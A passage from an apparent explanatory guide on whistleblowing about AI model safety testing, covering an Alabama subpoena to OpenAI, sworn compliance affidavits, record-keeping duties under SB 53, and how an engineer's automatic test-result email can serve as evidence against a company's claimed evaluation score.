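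Alabama's subpoena uses an unusual method to find witnesses. It orders OpenAI to identify every employee who has raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing, and to produce the related documents. The engineer who asked about missing safeguards would be on that list, and officials could interview everyone on it without revealing which of them had written to them. But the request also makes the company draw up a list of its internal critics, so a regulator that uses this method should remind the company of the laws against retaliation.

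Alabama also requires the people who compile OpenAI's response to provide a sworn affidavit of compliance. This gives them a personal reason to ask the evaluation team whether anything is missing, but it won't help if the team doesn't tell them.

Only a record-keeping duty addresses a company that routinely overwrites its results pages. The legislature could add one to SB 53, such as a requirement that developers keep every evaluation result for five years, so that a missing page would itself be a violation. A court could also impose a similar duty on a single company as part of an order to change its practices, though neither measure would recover pages already overwritten.

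### When a small document still makes the difference

Even with these remedies, an employee's own copy matters in a few situations. The record may disappear before any demand can reach the company. The company may deny that the record existed, or produce an altered one. The recipient of the report may have no power to demand the record. Or the case may depend on exact words that the company has deleted.

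Suppose the testing software automatically emails the evaluation team after each run, and the engineer has a message from 3 March that reads "C-118 complete: 12/50 solved, safeguards off." The engineer received it as part of the job and didn't search for it. It contains no attack code, customer data or legal advice. If the company now claims that the only March run scored 18 percent, the email is evidence against that claim, because 12 out of 50 is 24 percent.

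Such an email is also easier to authenticate than a screenshot. It has a sending time and a message ID, and everyone else on the team received a copy. Officials can demand those copies or question the recipients under oath. The email doesn't prove that the 12 successes were genuine or that the committee failed to approve the release, so the state would still need the company's other records.

The same reasoning rarely applies to bulk files such as transcripts, even when a subpoena has stalled, because they are dangerous to copy and hard to select from. In the OpenAI case, the title of an incident list would have been safer to send than the list itself, which might describe weaknesses that other organisations had not yet fixed.

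Even if the engineer received the email lawfully, they may not be allowed to send it outside the company. SB 53 doesn't specify how far it protects an employee who copies a company document, and forwarding the email to a personal account may break the company's rules. The engineer should get legal advice, if possible, before moving it.

The letter can mention the email without attaching it: "I have an automatic message from 3 March that gives this score." The official can then demand the team's copies at once, and ask for the engineer's own copy if the company says there are none. If the company is about to delete its old email, the engineer should say so in the first line.
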